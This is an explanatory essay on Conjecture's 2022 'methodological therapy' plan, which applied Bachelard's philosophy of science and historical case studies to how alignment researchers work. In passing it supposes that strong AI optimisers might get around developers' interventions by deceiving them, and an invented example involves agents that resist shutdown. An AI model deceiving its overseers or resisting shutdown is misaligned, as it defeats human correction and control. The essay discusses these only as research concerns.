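# Methodological therapy: Conjecture's 2022 plan to improve how alignment researchers work, and what became of it

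## Conjecture and its epistemology team in 2022

In September 2022, three people at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published a plan called methodological therapy for speeding up AI alignment research. They wanted to talk with working researchers, identify the methodological habits those researchers had stopped noticing, and broaden or replace the ones that no longer helped.

### A field without settled methods

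Alignment research aims to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what their developers and users intend. Its methods looked unsettled to some of the people working on it in 2022. One reason was that they had no agreed statement of the problem. The philosopher Florian Boge, in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, defines it as making the objectives people give machine-learning systems match human values, which is a different target from what a developer intends. Joe Carlsmith later wrote a set of notes called *What is it to solve the alignment problem* because people often talked about solving it and he wanted to pin down what that would mean. His answer depends partly on whether people could get a good share of the possible benefits of superintelligent AI agents.

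No one in 2022 had a superhuman AI system to test ideas on. Researchers could experiment on existing language models or reason about idealised agents, but then had to argue about whether the results applied to the systems they feared. Adam Shimi, who wrote up the therapy plan, had earlier compared the situation to curing a disease that has not appeared yet, with no patients to examine and no way to try a drug.

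Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people would have to succeed on the "first critical try", since a failure with a powerful enough system might leave nobody to learn from it. Others in the field thought this framing understated how much people could learn by trial and error on the tries that were not critical. Much of the case for special methods in alignment depends on this disagreement.

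### The company and its short timelines

Conjecture formed in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees, according to the company's *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (November 2022). The founders were Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. In April, Shimi opened a public question-and-answer thread, *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022), where Leahy said the company had been "in the making" for close to a year. Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a group that had trained large language models and released them openly. A few, including Shimi, had been independent researchers.

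In its launch announcement of 8 April, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* (2022), the company described itself as a for-profit business backed by venture capital from Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, among others. It also said it had "short timelines", meaning that its staff expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon, and they thought the first AGI would probably come from existing machine-learning methods. The short timelines put all its research under time pressure. The epistemology team had a horizon of 5 to 15 years in mind, which is short for a project in the philosophy of science.

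Conjecture announced three initial research directions. The first was a new way of thinking about large language models, as simulators of many different text-producing processes rather than as agents with their own goals. The second was mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour; Conjecture wanted techniques that would still work on models with many billions of parameters. The third was the history and philosophy of alignment. The staff planned to map the field's different approaches, translate between them, revisit ideas that researchers had dropped too fast and suggest new ones. They hoped this would make the field more varied without making it less productive, and that historical patterns would put its current assumptions into perspective. The company also planned an incubator for new conceptual researchers, managed by Shimi,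 which became Refine.

The third direction was the most unusual for a start-up, and Leahy treated it as a deliberate risk. When a reader of the April thread asked how Conjecture differed from Redwood Research, another alignment organisation, Leahy answered that Conjecture's agenda had "higher variance" because it added conceptual and "meta-level" research to work on current models.

### Shimi, Teixeira and Clothiaux

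By September the epistemology team had three members: Shimi, Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux. They used "epistemology" to mean the study of how people produce knowledge in science and technology, with the aim of producing it better. "Methodology" was their term for a pattern that sets out what research should look like and when to do a given activity, such as running an experiment. One example is the belief that you have to prove a statement to learn whether it is true.

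In *Methodological Therapy*, the post that presented the plan, Shimi (2022) credited Teixeira with the interviews and the interest in patterns that researchers actually have in mind. He credited Clothiaux with knowing the literature and widening the range of alternatives, for instance with more ways of doing experiments. He credited himself with the overall perspective and the metaphor of therapy, which he took from Gaston Bachelard, a French philosopher of science of the early twentieth century. The forum's dated list of the company's posts, *Conjecture (org)*, includes eight pieces from June to August 2022 on the difficulty of alignment, styles of research or pluralism, all under Shimi's name alone. Most of what outsiders can reconstruct of the team's thinking before September is therefore his.

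Shimi came to it from theoretical computer science. His doctoral thesis, *On the Power of Rounds* (2020), which he defended in Toulouse, is about distributed computing, the study of what several processes can compute together when messages may arrive late and machines may fail. In its partly philosophical introduction, he wrote that no intuition in a field matters more than the type of knowledge the field produces and how it produces it. Natural scientists build models and test their predictions against phenomena such as lightning or oxidation, whereas computer scientists study exact procedures and look for formal guarantees. Researchers in distributed computing also want guarantees, but they must first make assumptions about an uncertain physical world, and different assumptions lead to dozens of models, none of which is the best.

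In one of those models, a message can take any length of time to arrive. Shimi conceded that no real network behaves like that, but he defended such models because an algorithm that works under very weak assumptions still works under stronger ones. He later took roughly the same approach to alignment, asking which assumptions a result needs and what still holds without them.

In between, Shimi tried reading well-known alignment arguments as a complexity theorist might. Complexity theorists have proved that certain techniques cannot by themselves settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. So they can quickly dismiss a proposed proof that uses only those techniques. Shimi thought that Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI's competence does not fix its goals, could be used similarly in alignment, to dismiss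 any argument that a clever enough machine will be well-behaved simply because it is clever. On this reading, refuting the thesis on a technicality would miss the point unless the refutation also showed that such an argument could work.

Before Conjecture's launch he also set aside two months of research time to train himself, complaining that he spent so much time on other people's epistemic problems that he never built the tools to solve them. He read philosophy of science, physics, engineering, evolutionary biology and the principles of animation, and wrote seven posts under the title *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist*, including one on an analogy that helped bring about thermodynamics and another on going beyond passive hypothesis-testing. Among other things, he wanted to find experiments on present-day AI that would provide evidence about AGI, and ways to get more evidence from information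 already available, as Einstein had done. One reader, mildly sceptical of the switch from working on the problem to thinking about how to work on it, repeated the quip, usually credited to Richard Feynman, that philosophy of science is about as useful to scientists as ornithology is to birds.

Shimi's reply to that sort of doubt was, in effect, that scientists in other fields can ignore philosophy because their problems are easier to investigate. In *No One-Size-Fit-All Epistemic Strategy* (August 2022), he attributed the successes of physics partly to how easy it is to find things out about most physical problems, and only partly to the genius of physicists. He saw his job at Conjecture as matching ways of producing knowledge to the circumstances in which they work.

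### Six assumptions that alignment may not get

Shimi had made the full argument in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (June 2022). The phrase comes from the sociologists Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron, who had adapted it from Bachelard. It means constantly spelling out and questioning the assumptions behind one's concepts and experiments. For example, a careless sociologist might ask children to sort their games into three categories and, when they manage it, conclude that the categories are real, even though the sociologist supplied them. Shimi listed six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually make without noticing. Other fields lack one or another of them, but he argued that alignment is unique in having all six under threat at once.

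He called the first *boundedness*, meaning that the problem has limits and people can estimate them. Bridge builders know roughly what loads to expect, and cryptographers mostly prove their systems safe against attackers with limited computing power. Alignment researchers had no comparable limit on "optimisation", Shimi's word for an AI's ability to figure things out and change the world, apart from the very loose ones set by physics. He saw three honest ways to proceed: find a solution that needs no bound, discover a real bound small enough to help, or impose one on the AI. He called assuming a convenient bound and hoping it holds "not an argument, just a wish".

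In 2022, alignment researchers lacked *direct access* to their subject because it was in the future. Geologists and evolutionary biologists often have a similar problem because their subject is in the past, whereas people who study fluids can experiment on them. Waiting to study powerful AI systems until they exist would work only if *iteration* were possible, meaning that people could safely try, fail and try again. The Apollo engineers could do this. Engines blew up and metal sheets warped in tests, and they kept fixing things until the equipment held. Shimi thought a badly directed AI of sufficient power might allow no such repairs, a problem alignment would share with nuclear war prevention and, to a degree, climate science. If so, researchers have to start before they have anything to experiment on.

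The fourth assumption, *relaxed ergodicity*, takes its name from statistical mechanics. The assumption holds when averaging over what a system might do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later, as with gas molecules in a box. A strong optimiser makes that estimate unreliable by steering towards outcomes that would otherwise be too unlikely to affect the average much. Shimi compared this to financial bets in which one extreme event can outweigh everything that came before. A researcher who looks only at how today's AI behaves could be misled in the same way as an investor who has seen only calm years.

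If *closedness* holds, researchers can study a phenomenon by itself or in a simplified setting. Physics experiments depend on this. It regularly fails in computer security, because attackers can exploit details that the designers' formal description leaves out, such as a processor's power use. A capable AI might likewise exploit whatever researchers had left out of their model. Shimi thought alignment theorists were more alert to this than people doing applied machine learning.

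The last assumption, which he named *Newtonian* and was least happy with, is that a system responds to a push in a straightforward way, as structural engineers can generally expect of a beam. This assumption fails for tumours, because when a drug blocks some of a cancer's signalling pathways, the cells may adapt and rely on the others. Shimi expected strong optimisers to behave similarly. If developers blocked one route to a result, the system would reach it by another, possibly by deceiving them.

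The failures also make each other worse. If the AI's power is unbounded, a failed first try could do unlimited damage, which makes iteration harder to defend. Without iteration, people cannot simply wait for direct access.

In the body of the post, Shimi asked only that researchers consider the six assumptions, and he welcomed arguments that one of them does hold. In an appendix he gave Conjecture's stronger position, that each assumption will break by default, so researchers must either do without it or enforce some version of it. This position depends on a prediction he took mostly from others, that future AI will reshape the world with great force and that no one will be able to interrupt it. Nearly all his reasons for doubting the assumptions rely on this prediction. He said that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and later writers had already made most of the points, and that his contribution was to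 state the assumptions and put them side by side.

The main objection in the comments was to that prediction. A reader of *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* argued that human engineering has already optimised the world a great deal, and that it is far from certain that a superintelligence could do things ordinary humans cannot. Much of the reader's optimism rested on this. The reply in the thread was that speed would be enough. If an AI could work out within a year or two what people would need a century to invent and learn to defend against, such as custom biological weapons, it would be no comfort that people would have got there eventually. This narrows the dispute to how fast an AI could work, but nobody in the exchange offered evidence for the year or two. At least one assumption on the list does not depend on the answer. Markets and tumours already get round interventions without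 being superintelligent, so the Newtonian assumption could fail even for fairly modest AI systems.

Other comments were about clarity. Robert Kirk asked whether "Newtonian" covered two separate ideas: that complex systems are hard to predict, and that a strong optimiser will find any path left open. Shimi replied that the assumption was basically that one can predict the result of an intervention without understanding the mechanism in detail, because the mechanism is simple. Kirk suggested "Predictable Dynamics" as a better name. Another reader at first took the six items for Shimi's own beliefs, and proposed replacing each heading with its opposite, so that "boundedness" would become "unboundedness".

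When the team presented its therapy plan in September, it used this argument to explain why alignment researchers in particular should want help with method. Shimi wrote that the team believed alignment was fundamentally harder than the vast majority of science and technology, because so many simplifying assumptions are unavailable, and that people in other fields would have less reason to take up its results. The argument gives researchers a reason to examine the methods they have borrowed from physics or machine learning, which may mislead them if the six assumptions fail. It does not establish that better methods exist, or that three people reading the history of science could find them in time. Shimi's later essay *A Methodologist's Apology* makes this difficulty clearer. He argues that methods succeed by exploiting regularities that happen to exist in the world, and that open problems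 are hard because they lack the regularities people know how to exploit. He counts alignment among those problems, with "next to no progress in ten years".

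## How methodological therapy was meant to work

The epistemology team believed that better models of how people produce knowledge would improve alignment research, but Shimi admitted at the start of the September post that it had not managed to explain how, either to itself or to sympathetic outside reviewers. Above all, it had not explained how such models would lead to *quick* improvements, which Conjecture needed because it had short timelines.

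In methodological therapy, the team would look for researchers' unnoticed habits, ask what they wanted to learn, and draw on the history and philosophy of science for alternatives. The idea followed a round of interviews in which alignment researchers described what slowed them down. Shimi thought it might be a mistake simply to help them do those things faster, because they might not need to do them at all.

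### How a method turns into a habit

Shimi thought methodologies were useful, since someone who understands how proofs or experiments work can do more than someone who doesn't. But a researcher who knowingly adopts a method as one way of approaching a problem can in time forget that it was a choice, so that the method seems to be part of the problem itself. The method is then "cached", a term from computing, where a cache stores a result to save working it out again. Shimi thought this happens to almost every methodology, and that researchers then keep the method unless it fails spectacularly. If it only adds a year of work or hides an easier route, they have no particular reason to reconsider it.

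A cached methodology can lead a researcher to do something unnecessary, or to do something necessary too narrowly. For instance, people who think experiments exist only to refute hypotheses may never run exploratory experiments that suggest new ones. Shimi blamed the textbook "scientific method" for hiding this role of experiments, as well as the work of coming up with good hypotheses. He also claimed that almost every science formed after the early successes of physics copied physicists' methods where they no longer worked, though he named none of these sciences.

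One reader, a former physicist, asked in the comments why smart and curious people would work like this, and answered partly from experience. As a doctoral student, the reader had used the supervisor's method to get started quickly while trying to understand the reasons for it. Pressure to keep publishing and the fun of doing mathematics on top of unexamined assumptions left too little time for that. The reader concluded that good thinking about method depends on not having competing incentives. This diagnosis differs from Shimi's. The reader had already known that the assumptions needed checking, so a therapist who pointed them out would have changed little, while a year of funding might have done more.

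### What the team took from Bachelard

Bachelard's version of the therapy metaphor was psychoanalysis, and he subtitled *La formation de l'esprit scientifique* (1938) "contribution to a psychoanalysis of objective knowledge". He argued that what holds science back lies in the act of knowing itself, rather than in the complexity of nature or the weakness of the senses. He called these hindrances epistemological obstacles, meaning ingrained ideas that slow thought or even send it backwards. The obstacles his chapters cover include trust in first impressions, over-general knowledge, familiar images such as the sponge, and the "myth of digestion". He thought people keep such ideas partly out of attachment to what they worked hard to learn, and he compared the educated man who goes over the same learning again and again to a miser with his gold.

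Bachelard came closer to the team's subject in an earlier book, *Le nouvel esprit scientifique* (1934), where he wrote that even an excellent method eventually stops being fruitful unless its users find a new object for it. This differs slightly from caching, because the method wears out even if people still notice it, but the practical advice would be much the same.

Scientists get past an obstacle through what Bachelard's readers call an epistemological rupture. Shimi's leading example is relativity. Before 1905, physicists took it for granted that if two distant events happen at the same time, they do so for everyone, and hardly anyone recognized this as an assumption. Einstein could give it up once he had exposed it by asking how observers could establish it. They might exchange light signals, but if light travels at the same speed for all of them, observers moving relative to one another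 will disagree about which distant events happened at the same time.

Bachelard would probably have approved of the example. He dated the "new scientific mind" to exactly 1905 and wrote a book on relativity. He also pointed to Albert Michelson, who tried to detect the ether, the medium that physicists supposed light to travel through. Michelson found nothing and died still believing that the experiment needed a correction he hadn't found. Other physicists, without needing a new measurement, changed their idea of what the experiment was about and decided that a result which was negative in Newton's system was positive in Einstein's.

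Shimi uses Bachelard fairly on the central point, that scientists make progress by bringing ingrained patterns to light and reshaping them. He is also right about the phrase *philosophie du non*, which English translators render as "philosophy of no". The French *non* is both the word "no" and the prefix in "non-Euclidean", and Bachelard wanted both senses. Non-Euclidean geometry extends geometry and shows from outside where the limits of Euclid's system lie, but Bachelard wrote that it was not made to contradict that system. A therapist working in that spirit would leave a researcher's method in place and show where it stops being useful.

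Shimi's dates are less reliable. He says in a footnote that French students had been learning about ruptures for over fifty years when Thomas Kuhn's book on scientific revolutions came out. Kuhn published in 1962, only 24 years after the 1938 date that Wikipedia's *Epistemological rupture* gives for Bachelard's notion.

A more serious difficulty is that Bachelard's obstacles are mostly ideas about nature, whereas the team wanted to change how people do research. Universal simultaneity and action at a distance (the idea that bodies affect each other across empty space) are both beliefs about the world. Shimi says Faraday and Maxwell had to correct the second. He adds that all three men also worked differently from other physicists of their time, but he does not show that a habit of *method* had held them back. "Rupture" is also a strong word for what the team mostly had in mind, which was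 adjustments to how one person spends the working week. Kingston University's *Epistemological Break* uses the word to mean a radical break with earlier, ideological conceptions, and for the philosopher Hub Zwart a rupture separates science from literary fiction.

The team also left out two parts of Bachelard's thought that it might have needed. The first was his aim to psychoanalyse researchers' *interests*, the satisfactions that tie them to a way of thinking. A theorist who has spent ten years getting good at proofs may have attachments that no list of alternatives will loosen. The second was his view that science should move from images through geometry to full abstraction. Shimi and his colleagues were pluralists who admired Faraday's pictures of lines of force. This made them more flexible, but it left them without Bachelard's standard for judging whether one method was better than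 another.

Shimi acknowledged that all of this was difficult. He quoted Yudkowsky, who had written in 2008 about Einstein's way of working from known laws with little new data and warned people to remember the famous cases in which "attempted armchair reasoning lost".

### Six questions and an invented theorist

Shimi set out six questions to guide the therapy but gave no worked case. The case below is invented, but it uses his example of a cached methodology, the belief that you have to prove a statement to learn whether it is true. A theorist has spent eight months trying to prove that a certain kind of idealised agent will never resist being switched off. She has no proof, and when asked what she has learned, she says "nothing".

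The therapist first asks about her *epistemic aims*, meaning what she is trying to accomplish. She answers "a proof", which is an activity and not an aim, so he keeps asking. He learns that she wants to decide whether to spend the next two years on agents of this kind, and for that she only has to be fairly confident that the statement is true. If she were certifying a system before its release, she would need more confidence, and the eight months would look much better spent.

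He then tries to work out which *cached methodologies* she is following. People rarely volunteer these, so he has to listen for them. She mentions that she spent most of March looking for a counterexample and didn't find one, but she leaves this out when she describes what she knows. She seems to be following a rule that only a proof counts. She might well deny this if he asked her directly, which is a good reason to study the patterns researchers actually follow, as Teixeira had urged, and not just the ones they say they follow.

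These two questions keep the therapist talking with a real person. Without that conversation, Shimi warned, therapy turns into an academic exercise in sharing models that may have little to do with the problem. But he also thought a therapist who only listens is little help, so the team had to do historical research as well.

Part of that research looks for *alternatives for the epistemic aims*, meaning other methods that earlier scientists and inventors used to get what this researcher wants. Clothiaux's interest in widening the options belongs here. The theorist wants to judge whether a statement is true without having a proof. Complexity theorists have long done this for the claim that P does not equal NP, and number theorists had checked Fermat's Last Theorem for exponents into the millions before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. The theorist could simulate many small agents and search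 systematically for one that resists, or she could work out what else would have to be true if her statement were false and see whether any of it is plausible.

The *history of methodologies* starts from the method instead of the aim. It covers what a method allowed people to do, what its limits were, and how it failed once they stopped questioning it. Mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before anyone gave it rigorous foundations, so a strict rule of proof first would have held them back a great deal. But checking cases has also misled people. The Mertens conjecture, a statement about whole numbers, held in every case that anyone had computed, until Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved it false in 1985. The therapist needs to know both stories. Shimi was glad to find that the therapist can ignore a traditional question in the philosophy of science, whether scientific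 theories describe reality or are only useful instruments.

Shimi included a question about the *value of the cached methodology* because a team that replaced a habit without understanding its purpose could slow research down. The theorist's habit of seeking proofs protects her from statements that look true but aren't. It may protect her better than it would a number theorist, because a capable AI might seek out the one situation in a billion where her statement fails, which her simulations would probably have missed. Trying to write a proof also makes her state her assumptions, which other people can then criticize.

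Finally, the therapist considers the *risks of methodological therapy*, the harm he could do by exposing or replacing the habit. She might give up on proofs and trust her simulations too much. She might also spend half a year becoming a mediocre programmer when she was already an excellent mathematician. A sensible and fairly modest result would be that she keeps proof as the standard for any final guarantee, but spends a few weeks looking for counterexamples before she starts her next proof.

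A conversation like this is hard for the therapist. He has to know something about the researcher's agents, as well as the history of mathematics, to say how far she should trust a failed search for counterexamples. Three people would have had to do this for every kind of alignment research they took on.

### Would a little therapy have been enough?

Full answers to all six questions could take historians of science decades, and Shimi granted that if the team had to finish first, it would probably not help much within 5 to 15 years. But he was "not too worried" about whether the plan was robust to scaling down, meaning that a small part of it would be useful without the rest. He thought answering even one or two of the questions would probably help, since researchers who understand their own aims and habits can already adapt better to new situations. He also expected partial progress on better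 methods to bring quick and continuing gains, because big advances in science often come from fairly small changes in method.

Whether answering only one or two of the questions would help depends on which ones the team answers. Knowing the theorist's aim and her hidden rule might save her months even if nobody studied any history. Answering only the historical questions would not help in the same way. By Shimi's own account, history without contact with researchers is the academic exercise he wanted to avoid. Nor can anyone assess the value of a habit, or the risk of changing it, before finding the habit. A small amount of therapy could therefore plausibly help only if it began with the researcher, as the team planned.

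Shimi also said the researcher has to be "agentic enough", which roughly means ready to act on the new understanding without much further guidance. This is a lot to assume, because people who can examine their own habits and devise something better are probably those who need a therapist least.

His point about small changes in method is weaker still. Historians mostly remember the small changes that led to big advances, so those cases are weak evidence of what a typical change will do. A small change can also take a long time to find. Einstein's revision of simultaneity can be stated in a few sentences, but it came more than two centuries after Newton's *Principia*. Shimi offered no estimate of how much faster a researcher might become.

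The argument does support a low-effort trial, such as a few hours of conversation. Alignment was such a small field in 2022 that saving one good researcher from a wasted year would have justified quite a few such hours.

### Why alignment researchers in particular

Shimi acknowledged that the mechanism was not specific to AI. Apart from the choice of people to interview, his arguments seemed to apply to the rest of science, and the team expected its work to make people better at science in general. He still thought alignment would benefit most, for two reasons. The team would work directly with alignment researchers, so its short-term help would fit their aims and habits and transfer less easily to other people. Alignment also needed such help more than other fields did because of its six doubtful assumptions.

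Direct contact with alignment researchers makes the service specific to alignment, but not the ideas behind it. A team that talked only to marine biologists would end up with therapy for marine biologists in the same way. By Shimi's own account, the more ambitious results should work across all of science, so machine-learning researchers could use them too, including those who were making AI more powerful. The argument from difficulty is the only reason to expect otherwise, and it depends on the contested prediction about how powerful and uncontrollable future AI will be.

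This argument is also in tension with Bachelard, who told his readers to look for obstacles in the knower and not in the complexity of the phenomena. The team thought alignment needed special methods largely because of the nature of its subject. Both can be true, but a researcher who is stuck because nobody has a superhuman AI to study will not get unstuck by examining cached habits.

### Friction, and whom to help first

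The first commenter on the post supported the goal, and thought it even more clearly right if AGI was further away, but doubted that a new method would often be better than the old one in every respect. The rest of a researcher's work will have adapted to the old method, so some initial friction is normal and not necessarily a bad sign. Ordinary therapy also tends to take things apart before putting them back together. The commenter suggested that the team try to predict such side effects in advance.

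Shimi agreed that replacing a researcher's methodology was a massive step, and probably premature until the team understood both the researcher's approach and knowledge production much more deeply. In his model, replacement came late, after the team had shown the researcher their cached methodology and presented historical alternatives to make more approaches seem credible. This makes the plan safer than the word "therapy" might suggest, but also more modest, since for some time the team would mostly be offering researchers observations about themselves and well-chosen history.

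The reader raised a related worry that a researcher's habits may support one another and form a local maximum, where every small change makes things worse even though a better set of methods exists. If so, the steady gains that Shimi expected from partial progress would not appear, and a researcher who made one small change and found it unhelpful would reasonably change back. To find better alternatives, the reader proposed interviewing a few carefully chosen people outside alignment, especially people who manage without some method that most alignment researchers use. Shimi had not thought of this and said he would look out for chances to do it, though he expected it to be less efficient than studying history, where one can usually tell in hindsight whether a method worked.

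They differed more over whom to help. The post gave priority to established researchers because the team was small and because tools that worked for them should later help the team build tools for newcomers. The reader agreed that the team should study how experienced people work, but thought newcomers were probably safer to experiment with. If an experiment on newcomers goes wrong, the field loses less research, and even complete failure is likely to teach the team something. Shimi answered that established researchers have a record of past work, which makes it easier to judge whether the help is working, and that they have more practice in learning and using new models. He was not very worried about harming them, because the early steps were much milder than replacing a method, though the team was still looking into the risks.

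The record of past work is probably a smaller advantage than Shimi implied. A theorist may have only a few important results in five years, so a good year after therapy could easily be luck. With newcomers, the team could have compared several people who started at about the same time, some with therapy and some without. The team did not choose strictly between the two groups. For the first trial, Shimi named Conjecture's own interpretability team and the newcomers in Refine.

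## The evidence offered: interviews and the history of science

The team's case for therapy started from interviews with alignment researchers. The team then used four episodes from the history of science to argue that the researchers might not need to do what they found hardest.

### A handful of interviews

Shimi wrote that the team had interviewed "a handful" of alignment researchers, and he named five from outside the company. John Wentworth was an independent researcher who wanted to know why different minds arrive at the same abstractions. Vanessa Kosoy was building a mathematical theory of learning agents. Evan Hubinger and Abram Demski worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit known for theoretical work on alignment. Steve Byrnes, a physicist by training, studied the brain to learn how AGI might work. The other interviewees were Conjecture researchers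 and participants in Refine.

The team asked directly about bottlenecks, and more generally about how people spent their time. Some interviewees could name their bottlenecks, while others didn't really see any but could say which parts of their research took the most time or effort. Interviewees mentioned running experiments most often, followed by formalizing intuitions (turning a hunch into exact definitions), unifying scattered insights, and proving theorems.

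Shimi published no counts or transcripts, and he described the questions only in outline. In a sample this small, one or two different interviewees could have changed the order of the list. Readers also can't tell who complained about what. Theorists might find experiments laborious because they seldom run any, while Conjecture's interpretability researchers might find them laborious because they do little else, and the two groups would need different help. The list also mixes bottlenecks with activities that take a lot of effort, which can happen just because they make up most of the job.

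The interviewees were also close to the interviewers. Some were colleagues, some were in a programme that Shimi managed, and the five outsiders all wrote for the same online forum as he did. None of the five worked at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, where much of the experimental work on alignment took place. Interviews like these can suggest further questions and show that some capable researchers struggled with experiments and proofs, but not how common those difficulties were in the field.

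A commenter suggested interviewing people outside alignment as a source of alternatives. Those interviews would also have given the team a comparison. If chemists and economists also put running experiments at the top of their lists, the finding would apply to research in general and give no special reason to treat alignment researchers. Shimi preferred to rely on history, but the team couldn't ask past scientists such as Faraday what they would have done with a different method.

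### Real pains and wrong cures

The team's first reaction was that none of the four activities on the list is strictly necessary for producing knowledge. Shimi compared the researchers to customers, who tend to be right about what bothers them but may not ask for what would help. He quoted the novelist Neil Gaiman, who tells writers that readers are nearly always right that something is wrong with a story and nearly always wrong about how to fix it. On this view, the researchers had correctly reported where their time and hard thinking went, but helping them run experiments faster might still be a mistake if they could learn the same things with less effort in some other way.

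The comparison is loose. Shimi doesn't report that any interviewee proposed a fix. The interviewees answered questions about bottlenecks and time, and the team thought of the obvious response, "speed this up", and then doubted it. Gaiman's advice also assumes that the author knows the work best and should choose the fix. In a research project the author is the researcher, and the epistemology team is more like the reader, who may well notice that something is wrong and then, by Gaiman's rule, suggest the wrong fix.

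Even if an activity is not strictly necessary, it may still be the easiest way for a particular person to find something out. To show that an activity was worth skipping, the team also needed cases in which people got the knowledge they wanted with less effort. Shimi offered four, described each in one sentence, and promised fuller posts on all but the first.

### Einstein without new experiments

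According to Shimi, Einstein worked out special and general relativity without new experiments, by treating the known laws of physics as a condensed record of earlier data. This is accurate but incomplete. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity reports no experiment of his own. It begins with a puzzle he found by thinking about Maxwell's theory. Physicists explained the current in a coil of wire near a magnet differently depending on whether the magnet or the coil was moving, although the current was the same in both cases.

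Einstein still relied heavily on other people's experiments. The same paper mentions the failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. General relativity starts from the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, which experimenters from Galileo to Loránd Eötvös had tested with increasing precision. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. When Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated the shift from an early version of general relativity in 1913, they got less than half the right amount, and Einstein later gave this as one of his reasons for abandoning that version.

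Einstein avoided running experiments by doing a great deal of formalizing and unifying, which were also on the interviewees' list. General relativity took him eight years, and for much of that time he struggled with a kind of geometry that he had to learn with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. Alignment researchers might find this hard to copy, because Einstein could rely on laws that summed up two centuries of measurement, and nobody has comparable laws for superhuman AI.

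### Faraday without equations

Shimi's second case is Michael Faraday, who found the key principles of electromagnetism through careful experiments and pictures of lines of force, without formalizing them. Faraday had little schooling in mathematics, and his papers contain almost no equations. Yet in 1831 he discovered that a changing magnetic field produces an electric current, and he later guessed that light might be a vibration in the lines of force.

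This case gives the team the most support of the four. Faraday made progress for decades on a subject he could not have put into mathematical form, and a rule to formalize first would have stopped him. James Clerk Maxwell, who did put it into that form, thought Faraday's way of picturing the phenomena was already mathematical, though it lacked the usual symbols. If so, Faraday had found a different kind of formalization, which fits Shimi's point that researchers often understand an activity too narrowly.

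But Faraday replaced formalization with thousands of experiments, and the interviewees complained most about running experiments. A theorist in 2022 who followed Faraday and gave up on exact definitions would have faced that problem instead of the difficulty of formalizing, which was second on the list. Physics also needed formalization eventually. Only with Maxwell's equations could physicists calculate the speed of electromagnetic waves and find that it matched the speed of light. Maxwell published that theory in 1865, 34 years after Faraday's discovery, while the epistemology team hoped to help within 5 to 15 years.

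### A temperature scale from many pieces

The third, more obscure case is the International Temperature Scale. Shimi says it gave thermometers a firm basis without unification, by carefully interpolating between "14 different scales and ranges" with several polynomials of degree 15. The idea is that metrologists, who specialize in measurement, combined several imperfect thermometers that work at different temperatures instead of waiting for one perfect thermometer.

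That is roughly right about the present version, the International Temperature Scale of 1990, but the figures are garbled. The scale has four main ranges, which overlap, and each has its own method. From coldest to hottest, the methods use the vapour pressure of helium, a gas thermometer, the electrical resistance of platinum, and the radiation from a hot body. The number 14 probably comes from the calibration points, since the scale assigns exact temperatures to 14 melting, freezing and triple points of pure substances, from hydrogen to copper. (At a triple point, a substance is solid, liquid and gas at once.) One polynomial has degree 15, and it converts the resistance of platinum into a temperature below the triple point of water. The main formulas for platinum have degrees 12 and 9.

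The choice of example is a bigger problem than the errors. Metrologists designed the scale to follow thermodynamic temperature, which Lord Kelvin defined in the mid-nineteenth century using a general theory of heat. They assigned temperatures to the calibration points by measuring them with instruments whose behaviour that theory predicts. The unification therefore came before the patchwork, which is a convenient way to put it into practice.

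Shimi could have made his point better with an earlier episode. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault wanted to know which thermometers to trust, but he couldn't work this out from any accepted theory of heat. So he checked whether thermometers of the same type gave the same readings. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he changed the density of the air. Regnault improved measurement without a unifying theory, although it took him years of laborious experiments.

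### Evidence for P ≠ NP, and a bad month for its relatives

The last case is the belief that P does not equal NP. Shimi says complexity theorists, lacking a proof, gathered evidence for this by connecting it to many other problems, "notably the breakdown of approximation algorithms".

The most important connection is the Cook–Levin theorem of the early 1970s. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for *every* problem whose solutions are easy to check. The complexity theorist Bill Gasarch writes in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that he finds this more persuasive than the long record of failed attempts to solve such problems quickly.

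Approximation offers subtler evidence that P does not equal NP. One problem is to satisfy as many clauses as possible in a formula whose clauses each contain three different variables. Choosing values at random satisfies seven-eighths of them on average. In the 1990s Johan Håstad proved that if P does not equal NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction. Algorithm designers have reached that limit but never passed it, and they have met similar limits in other problems. If P equalled NP, fast algorithms could pass these limits.

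So people can have good reasons to believe a mathematical statement that nobody has proved. But in this case, those reasons are the many related theorems that complexity theorists have proved.

In October 2026, several weaker beliefs of the same kind turned out to be false. One was about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. A similar hypothesis was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network takes about n³ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse*, with algorithms whose exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the central algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams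 simplified and extended it. The practical gain is tiny, since for a billion numbers the new 3SUM algorithm would save less than 2 per cent of the steps, even ignoring its extra overhead.

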